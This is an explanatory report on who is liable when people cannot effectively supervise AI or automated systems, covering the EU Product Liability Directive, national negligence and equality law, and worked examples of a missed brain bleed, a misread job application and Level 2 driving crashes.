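Fines do not compensate people who are harmed. The main EU law that does is Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states had to implement it in national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, but in early December it was unclear how many had done so. Delays matter because an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

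A scan reader sold in 2025 stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. A software update or the system's own continued learning can count as a substantial modification.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), confirms that software is a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a hospital that develops a scan reader for its own use. If the fault lies in a general-purpose model inside the scan reader, the patient may be able to claim against both the model's developer and the scan reader's provider.

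Manufacturers are liable even if they were not at fault. The injured person has to prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the design, the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use and any recall. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so an individual radiologist's unusually high or low expectations do not matter.

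Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union give the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. They also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. It is therefore hard for a provider to defend a bad review screen by pointing out that the manual tells radiologists to check every scan carefully.

The provider can still argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect software. A tool that misses 1% of bleeds is not necessarily defective, especially if radiologists miss more without it. Under the directive, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. The patient's argument will usually be stronger if the software hid information a radiologist needed or presented doubtful results as certain.

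A breach of Article 14 could make the case much easier to prove, because courts must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Article 14 aims to protect health and safety, so a patient has a good argument that it qualifies. But it will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and a patient injured before then would have to rely on medical device law.

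Other rules help claimants who cannot examine how an AI system works. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in an understandable form. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This rule does not require the claimant to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

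A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence looks weak for most oversight problems, because automation bias has been well known for decades and a provider can often find out through a trial that radiologists miss its software's errors.

### When someone else was also at fault

If the scan reader is defective and the radiologist was also careless, the patient can still claim the whole loss from the provider. Under Article 13 of the directive, the radiologist's fault does not reduce the provider's liability. The provider also cannot use its terms of service to limit the claim.

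The radiologist's conduct can still affect whether the provider is liable at all. The provider might argue that the software was safe enough for its intended use because a competent radiologist would easily have caught the error, or that the defect did not cause the injury because the radiologist never looked at the software's result. If either argument succeeds, the provider owes nothing under the directive.

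If the injured person was at fault, the court may reduce or refuse compensation. In Level 2 driving, a pedestrian hit by a defective car can claim the full loss from the carmaker even if the driver was looking at a phone, but if that driver is injured, the carmaker can rely on the driver's inattention to reduce the driver's claim.

Companies liable under the directive for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them. The company that pays can then recover from the others under national law. For instance, a provider that compensates a patient may be able to recover from the developer of a defective model, unless the developer is a small company and the provider waived that right by contract.

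Ordinary deployers such as hospitals are outside this system because they are not manufacturers, importers or sellers. Whether a provider can recover part of the compensation from an overloaded hospital depends on national law and the contract between them.

A hospital that worries about the software's design could ask the provider to promise a fixed payment if human oversight fails. In Bauer's model, the payment may have to exceed the hospital's loss because the hospital may be unable to prove the failure. If a failure would cost the hospital €100,000 and it has a 50% chance of proving it, the provider must promise €200,000 to cover the loss on average. Courts in some countries would reduce such a payment as a penalty, although German courts generally cannot when a merchant made the promise. The promise is also worth no more than the provider can pay, and Bauer notes that insurers began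 excluding generative AI from some policies in January 2026.

### What national law covers

The directive leaves other national claims intact, including those for breach of contract and negligence. A patient who wants compensation from the hospital has to bring one of these claims.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. For a deployer, that fault could have been failing to monitor the system as instructed or to suspend it when necessary. Bauer writes that the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and that no successor is planned.

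The withdrawal leaves claimants with better tools against providers than against deployers. A patient who sues the provider can use the Product Liability Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions. But the best evidence of an excessive caseload is in the hospital's records, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties, such as the hospital, to national law.

A patient who sues for negligence usually has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the injury. A breach of Article 26 would be useful evidence against a hospital, though national courts will decide how much weight to give it.

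Most countries also make employers liable for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. In France, private employers generally cannot escape this liability by showing that they chose and supervised the employee carefully. In Germany, employers sometimes can if the claim is in tort, the law of wrongs outside contract. But a German hospital that has a treatment contract with the patient is liable for the negligence of the staff it uses to carry out that contract.

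Employer liability of this kind usually depends on whether the employee did something wrong. If no competent radiologist could have caught the error, the radiologist may not have been negligent, and the hospital may not be liable for the radiologist's conduct. The patient would then have to show that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it assigned twice as many scans as anyone could check.

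### The patient with a missed bleed

Suppose the hospital buys its scan reader in 2029, when all of these rules apply. The software reports "no bleeding" on a patient's scan. The radiologist, who has two minutes per scan, accepts the result. The bleed goes untreated, and the patient suffers brain damage and losses of €600,000.

A market surveillance authority could order the provider to correct the software and fine it for a breach of Article 14. It could also fine the hospital for failing to give the radiologist the necessary support, if national law allows fines against that kind of hospital. The patient would receive none of the fines, but the authority's findings could be useful evidence in a claim for compensation.

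Brain damage is a personal injury, so the Product Liability Directive covers it. The table shows who would probably be liable to the patient, depending on what went wrong. In each case, the patient can recover the €600,000 only once.

| What caused the missed bleed | Provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The screen hid information, and a well-supported radiologist would also have missed the bleed | €600,000, if the court finds a defect | Nothing, unless it should have suspended the software |
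| The software was as safe as people may expect, but the radiologist needed four minutes | Nothing | €600,000, for its own negligence |
| The screen was defective and the radiologist had too little time | €600,000 | Up to €600,000, under national law |
| The software was as safe as people may expect, and a well-supported radiologist would also have missed the bleed | Nothing | Nothing |

In the third row, the patient can choose whom to sue. If the provider pays and a national court later holds the hospital responsible for half, the provider may recover €300,000 from it. The patient does not have to wait for that dispute to end or worry about whether the hospital can pay.

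Florida law would divide the €600,000 by percentage of fault. If a jury assigned 33% to the provider, as the Miami jury did to Tesla, the provider would owe €198,000 and the patient would have to seek the other €402,000 elsewhere. Under the EU directive, the provider of defective software owes the patient the full €600,000 and bears the risk of not recovering the hospital's share.

The last row shows that even a serious injury may leave nobody liable. The patient would then depend on social security, private insurance or a public compensation scheme. Nordic countries, for example, have patient insurance that can pay for some treatment injuries without proof of negligence.

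The radiologist may also face a claim, but probably would not bear most of the cost, because hospitals or their insurers usually pay. German labour courts also limit what an employer can recover from an employee. The employer recovers nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually the full amount for gross negligence. A radiologist who accepts a result after two minutes because the hospital allowed no more time is unlikely to be grossly negligent, but one who signs off on a scan without opening it might be.

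### The rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job in 2029 and the hiring tool gives her a score of 41 because it failed to read the part of her CV that lists ten years of relevant work. She ranks 215th of 400 applicants. The recruiter reviews only the top 20, so nobody sees her application.

The authorities have the same powers as in the patient's case. The fine might be larger, because its size depends partly on how many people the breach affected, and one faulty tool can misjudge thousands of applicants. But the applicant has far fewer ways to get compensation than the patient.

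The Product Liability Directive covers death, personal injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive, so she could not claim for lost salary or disappointment alone. If the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological illness, she could in theory claim for that, but she would have to link the illness to a defect in the software's safety.

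She could first ask the employer for an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act, which Eduverse also reproduces, lets people ask for the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and the role an Annex III system played in it. The explanation might show that the tool recorded no work experience for her, but it would not entitle her to any money. Article 86 doesn't cover the patient, because the scan reader is high-risk under Annex I.

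If the error is linked to a protected characteristic, EU equality law offers a better route. For example, the tool may put women at a disadvantage by handling career breaks badly. The applicant would have to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer would then have to prove that there was none. The recruiter's ignorance of the tool's bias would not be a defence.

Those facts are difficult for one person to find. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right under EU equality law to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a refusal to disclose any information can count against the employer. Since July 2026, equality bodies have had wider access to documents under the AI Act. They can request them from a market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or employer if necessary. An equality body could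 then find a pattern across hundreds of vacancies that an individual applicant could not see.

Compensation may still be modest. In Germany, an applicant who would not have been hired even without discrimination can receive at most three months' pay for non-financial harm.

People can also claim compensation under data protection law for damage caused by a breach of the rules on purely automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier say it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. That difficulty may help the applicant here, because the employer would struggle to show that a human considered an application nobody opened. The employer could argue that an exception applies, such as her explicit consent. She would also have to prove actual damage, since the Court of Justice has ruled that a breach alone is not enough.

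Her financial loss is uncertain because she might not have got the job. If it paid €40,000 more a year than she earns now and she had a one-in-five chance of getting it, she lost an expected €8,000 for each year she would have stayed. Some national courts compensate for a lost chance like this, but others require proof that she would probably have been hired.

An ordinary negligence claim is even weaker, because employers are largely free to choose whom they hire, as long as they do not discriminate, and German tort law usually does not compensate purely financial losses. She also has no contract with the software company. If the tool misread her CV only because of its layout, without disadvantaging a protected group, and she has no successful data protection claim, the employer may have to explain the mistake but will probably not have to compensate her.

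## Who should answer when nobody could have supervised

Under EU law, a patient who suffers brain damage after a check that no radiologist could have performed reliably may have nobody to claim compensation from. Whether that is fair depends on who should answer when supervision was not feasible, and "answer" can mean several things.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of responsibility. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "no bleeding" result is causally responsible for the missed bleed if doing so was one of the causes. Role responsibility covers the duties of the job, such as checking scans. Legal liability means that a court can impose a sanction. Moral responsibility includes deserving blame. A careless driver who causes a crash is usually responsible in all four senses. When supervision isn't feasible, one person may have caused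 the harm while another should pay for it, and possibly nobody deserves blame.

### The person who accepted the task

A driver who chooses to switch on a Level 2 system agrees to watch the road. Making this a clear personal duty also helps in an emergency, because nobody has to wonder whose job it is to brake. If drivers could blame the car afterwards, they would have less reason to watch. Laux and Ruschemeier include accountability for outcomes among the factors that psychologists connect with automation bias, which fits the idea that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result.

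A carmaker that has to pay for crashes caused by reckless owners will probably raise its prices, so careful owners will pay too. For example, €10 million in liability spread over 100,000 cars would add about €100 to the price of each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Tesla's appeal calls this kind of liability an "innovation tax".

The best reply is that a duty presupposes the ability to fulfil it. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can" and often trace it to Immanuel Kant. If a steering error becomes visible a tenth of a second before impact, the driver cannot have a duty to correct it. Having agreed to supervise the car does not change this, because the agreement does not make the driver react faster. Porter and colleagues similarly hold that the duties organisations assign should be practically achievable, given the person's capabilities and the support available.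 They consider it unrealistic to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. The argument about incentives fails for the same reason, since the threat of blame can make people try harder but cannot help them see an error that the screen does not show.

Being unable to act at the last moment is not always an excuse. A drunk driver may be physically unable to brake in time but could have taken a taxi. Baum and colleagues, drawing on work by their co-author, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, distinguish the chance to prevent a particular harm from an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. Someone who had only the earlier chance may still owe an explanation, even if they took every reasonable precaution and deserve no blame.

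Drivers have some of these earlier chances, and overloaded recruiters have very few. The carmaker and the employer had months or years to take precautions, so by this argument they usually have more to explain than the driver or the recruiter.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when people ignore this imbalance, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the technology at that person's expense. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

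One of her examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Because of misleading readings, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged that morning.

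Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

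Supervision may have been feasible on that flight. The crew had more than four minutes, and Elish accepts that at first they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. Her concept therefore applies whenever people receive more blame than their control justifies, even if supervision was feasible.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technician had no way to notice, and people blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of investigation had already traced the fault. By contrast, the public may settle on a culprit within days of a dramatic crash.

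That happened in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off. Coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same shift of blame in hospitals. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, the nurse who had to check its advice takes the blame.

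Elish writes about how the public and the press assign blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common it is. The cases are still a good reason to distrust the first explanation of an accident, especially when it comes from the company that built the system.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

People who favour clear personal duties assume that overseers will feel responsible and act accordingly. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how that feeling changes when software limits an overseer's choices. The 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video, the drone got into trouble and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI assistant greyed out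 actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Others could choose from all six. In the tenth video, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

Participants with one option felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six, with no significant difference among the three groups that had a real choice. Judgments of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so the one-option group did not shift responsibility to the developer. According to the paper's abstract, judgments of the AI's responsibility did not change either, but the detailed results show a difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

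The one-option group, which felt least responsible, also made the best decisions in the first nine videos, while two or four options brought no clear improvement over six. People with more options may have felt more responsible partly because they made more mistakes, and so probably had more avoidable crashes to feel responsible for. The task was a simulation with no real consequences, and Faas and colleagues did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone.

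These feelings do not determine who is responsible. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, and a participant with six useless options had no more control over it than a participant with one. But an overseer who carelessly ignores a clear warning is responsible even if they feel no guilt.

Other people's judgments are not a reliable guide either. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people one of five stories each, all about a partially automated car that suddenly asks the driver to take over and crashes when the driver fails to do so. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but they did not blame those drivers less or shift blame to the manufacturer. On a 100-point scale, they held the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver.

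That could be reasonable if the driver had chosen the distraction, as one did by looking for a podcast. But participants blamed drivers about as much when their minds had wandered. Such attitudes matter in practice because jurors may share them, and overseers who feel no responsibility may stop checking. They are evidence of what people believe, and the people in this study paid little attention to what the driver could have done.

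### The company that designed the system

Only the designer can change how sharply a car steers or what a review screen shows, and only the designer can see failures across all users. A driver whose car swerves once a year may dismiss it as a fluke, but a carmaker that collects data from 100,000 such cars would see about 100,000 swerves a year.

Koopman distinguishes a system's limitations from its misbehaviour. If a car never attempts to detect traffic lights, drivers can learn this and watch for the lights themselves. If a car suddenly swerves faster than an ordinary driver can correct, he considers that a design defect. After a crash blamed on driver inattention, he would also ask whether the car's monitoring had detected it and whether the car had then done anything to reduce the risk.

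*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) summarises how Koopman and the law professor William Widen would turn this into law. A court would treat the software as a "computer driver" and compare it with a reasonable human driver. The manufacturer would be liable for the computer driver's negligence, because it is the one that needs an incentive to make the software safe. *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility* (2019) also argues that automated cars will eventually need a new legal regime, which should compensate people more effectively than the existing rules on negligent drivers and defective products.

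Economists and lawyers support this approach with the more general argument that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid them. The argument is usually credited to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi.

Suppose 100,000 cars have a Level 2 system that leads to ten crashes, each costing €1 million. Better driver monitoring would prevent all ten and cost €50 per car, or €5 million. Drivers could also prevent them by giving up the system, but each driver values it at €200, so they would lose €20 million in total. If the carmaker has to pay for the crashes, it will spend €5 million on monitoring to save €10 million. If the drivers have to pay, each faces an expected cost of €100, which is less than the €200 the system is worth to them, so they keep using it and the crashes continue.

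Well-informed buyers would solve the problem themselves by paying €50 extra for a car with better monitoring. The argument for making the carmaker pay is therefore strongest when buyers do not know how risky the system is or when the victims are pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase.

The best reply is that designers do not receive all the benefits of a safer product. Suppose the same system, which causes ten crashes, also prevents 30 that drivers would otherwise have caused. A carmaker that is liable for the ten pays €10 million, but it earns something from the 30 only if buyers will pay for the extra safety. If they will not, it may withdraw a system that saves lives.

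This is a good reason not to charge designers for every accident involving their products, but it is weaker when a cheap improvement would have prevented the harm. In the example, the carmaker can keep the system, add the monitoring and pay €5 million instead of €10 million. The designer is also not always the cheapest avoider, since a driver can put down a phone at no cost. And because the argument concerns costs rather than blame, a company might be the cheapest avoider of an accident without having done anything wrong.

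### The organisation that put the system to work

A hospital chooses its scan-reading software, can stop using it at any time, and sets the radiologists' caseload. If halving the time per scan saves the hospital €300,000 a year, it seems unfair to leave injured patients or an overworked radiologist with the cost of the extra mistakes. The hospital is also best placed to see the software, the staff and the workload together.

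The best argument against making the hospital answer for a hidden fault is that it may know no more about the fault than its radiologists do. It cannot inspect the model or redesign the screen, and a small clinic may not be able to run a proper trial. Profit is also a weak basis for deciding who should answer, because the software company profits from the same sale, while a public hospital may spend its savings on treating other patients. The hospital's ignorance is a fair excuse only if a reasonable trial would have missed the fault.

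Applied to a private car, the argument would make the driver responsible, because the driver chose the system, benefits from it and decides when to use it. But the driver can't make supervision easier in the ways a hospital can, so choosing and benefiting are not enough to justify the same responsibility.

### Everyone, in proportion to control

Most failures have more than one cause, so it seems natural to divide responsibility according to how much control each party had. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on emergency teams that work with swarms of drones, describes distributed responsibility as shared, traceable and actionable across several actors and phases of a system's life. It also cites the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who identify four kinds of responsibility gap: nobody can fairly be blamed, nobody can give the people affected an explanation, nobody can give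 the public one, or nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Sharing responsibility could help with all four by giving each party a defined task before anything goes wrong.

Suppose a scan reader's screen hides information, the hospital allows too little time per scan, and a patient suffers a loss of €600,000. A court might decide that the provider had 60% of the control, the hospital 35% and the radiologist 5%, so they would owe €360,000, €210,000 and €30,000 respectively.

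One difficulty is that who had control depends on the moment chosen. In *Benavides*, the driver had nearly all the control in the last seconds, but Tesla had designed the system years earlier. No formula converts these two kinds of control into percentages.

Dividing the cost can also discourage prevention. If a €400,000 redesign would have prevented the €600,000 loss, it was worth doing. But the provider would have saved only its own share of €360,000, so it had a financial reason not to make the change.

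Baum and colleagues think several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so assigning more responsibility to one does not leave less for the others. This works well for explanations, since a full account from the provider does not excuse the hospital from giving its own. The same reasoning cannot be applied to compensation, because the patient should receive €600,000 only once, and Baum and colleagues treat payment as a separate question.

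### Do not sell it on that condition

Asking who should answer after an accident may be too late, because the mistake was to sell a system whose safety depended on something people cannot reliably do. Baum and colleagues argue that if nobody can make an AI agent genuinely overseeable, morality requires its deployment to wait, whether or not Article 14 also bars the sale. Companies can reach the same conclusion voluntarily. Elish reports that Google changed the focus of its self-driving car programme after deciding it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human in difficult situations.

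The case for this position is that a seller does not need to rely on a supervisor if the system is safe enough without one, and a supervisor who cannot do the job will not make an unsafe system safe enough.

The best reply is that unreliable supervision can still be useful. Suppose that in every 10,000 scans, radiologists working alone miss ten bleeds, the software alone misses nine, and the two together miss six. The radiologists catch only three of the software's nine errors, so their supervision is unreliable. But banning the combination and returning to radiologists alone would mean four more missed bleeds.

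The seller could meet this objection by telling hospitals and regulators that the software and the radiologist together miss six bleeds, and letting them decide whether that is acceptable. It should not assume that the radiologist will catch all nine errors and then blame the radiologist for the six that get through.

Faas and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether the law should require a human at all in some of these systems. In their experiment, performance improved only when people had no meaningful choice, and it is hard to see what safety a person adds by approving the only option.

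Refusing to sell such systems would prevent some accidents, but it does not settle who should compensate the victims when a company sells one anyway.

### Where the answers disagree

Four examples cover the three reasons supervision can be infeasible, with separate examples for too many cases and too little information. The table shows who would be responsible under each position, or what would have to be done before the sale. The cars are privately owned.

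| Position | Too little time: a steering error leaves half a second | Fading attention: a driver's mind wanders after an uneventful hour | Too many cases: a radiologist has two minutes for a four-minute check | Too little information: no single application reveals a hiring tool's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who accepted the task | Driver | Driver | Radiologist | Recruiter |
| The designer | Carmaker | Carmaker | Provider, if it designed or advertised the software for that pace | Provider |
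| The deploying organisation | Driver, as the person who chose the system | Driver, as the person who chose the system | Hospital | Employer |
| Shares in proportion to control | Almost entirely the carmaker | Mainly the carmaker, partly the driver | Mainly the hospital | Mainly the provider, partly the employer |
| No sale on that condition | The car must limit or correct the error itself | The carmaker must show that its measures keep drivers attentive | The software may go on sale, but not for use at that pace | The tool needs a review of many decisions together |

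The steering error is the easiest case. The driver cannot react in time or change how the system steers, so holding the driver responsible conflicts with the principle that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. It also wouldn't prevent such errors, unless it deterred people from using the system. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose a set period after the car hands over control during which a court could not find the driver partly at fault.

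People disagree most about who is responsible when a driver's attention fades. It is reasonable to hold drivers partly responsible for choosing to pick up a phone, but much less reasonable to hold them responsible when their minds wander after the automation has worked flawlessly for an hour.

A crash record may not show which of these happened, since a camera can fail to detect that a driver's mind has wandered. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, want legislation to specify when a supervising driver is partly at fault. They worry that manufacturers could otherwise use the complexity of the arrangement to avoid liability in cases they deserve to lose. Clear rules would help drivers too, but a rule that treated every lapse as negligence would bring back the moral crumple zone.

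If a radiologist has too many scans to check, but the provider designed a good screen and specified a sensible caseload, responsibility falls on the hospital as the deploying organisation, because it could have hired more staff or used the software for fewer scans. The argument that liability should fall on the cheapest avoider gives the same result, although people often use it against manufacturers. The radiologist could not do the checks but could perhaps have reported that they were impossible. If so, the radiologist may have to answer for not reporting the problem, but not for each missed bleed.

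Responsibility for the biased hiring tool can change over time. At first, only the provider may be able to detect the bias, because it can test the tool on thousands of applications before selling it. After a year, the employer has enough results of its own to check for bias. If the employer finds it and keeps using the tool, the employer becomes responsible for the rejections that follow, while the provider remains responsible for the design.

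In each of these examples, somebody could have made the supervision feasible or prevented the harm in another way at a reasonable cost. The case for holding that party responsible is the strongest, and that party is rarely the overseer. The examples would be harder to judge if no affordable redesign, extra staff or automatic safeguard existed. That would leave only the provider's decision to sell the system and the deployer's decision to use it. If both knew the risk and reasonably concluded that the system would prevent more harm than it caused, neither may deserve blame. The person it injured would still need compensation, which the companies and customers who benefit from the system could fairly pay.
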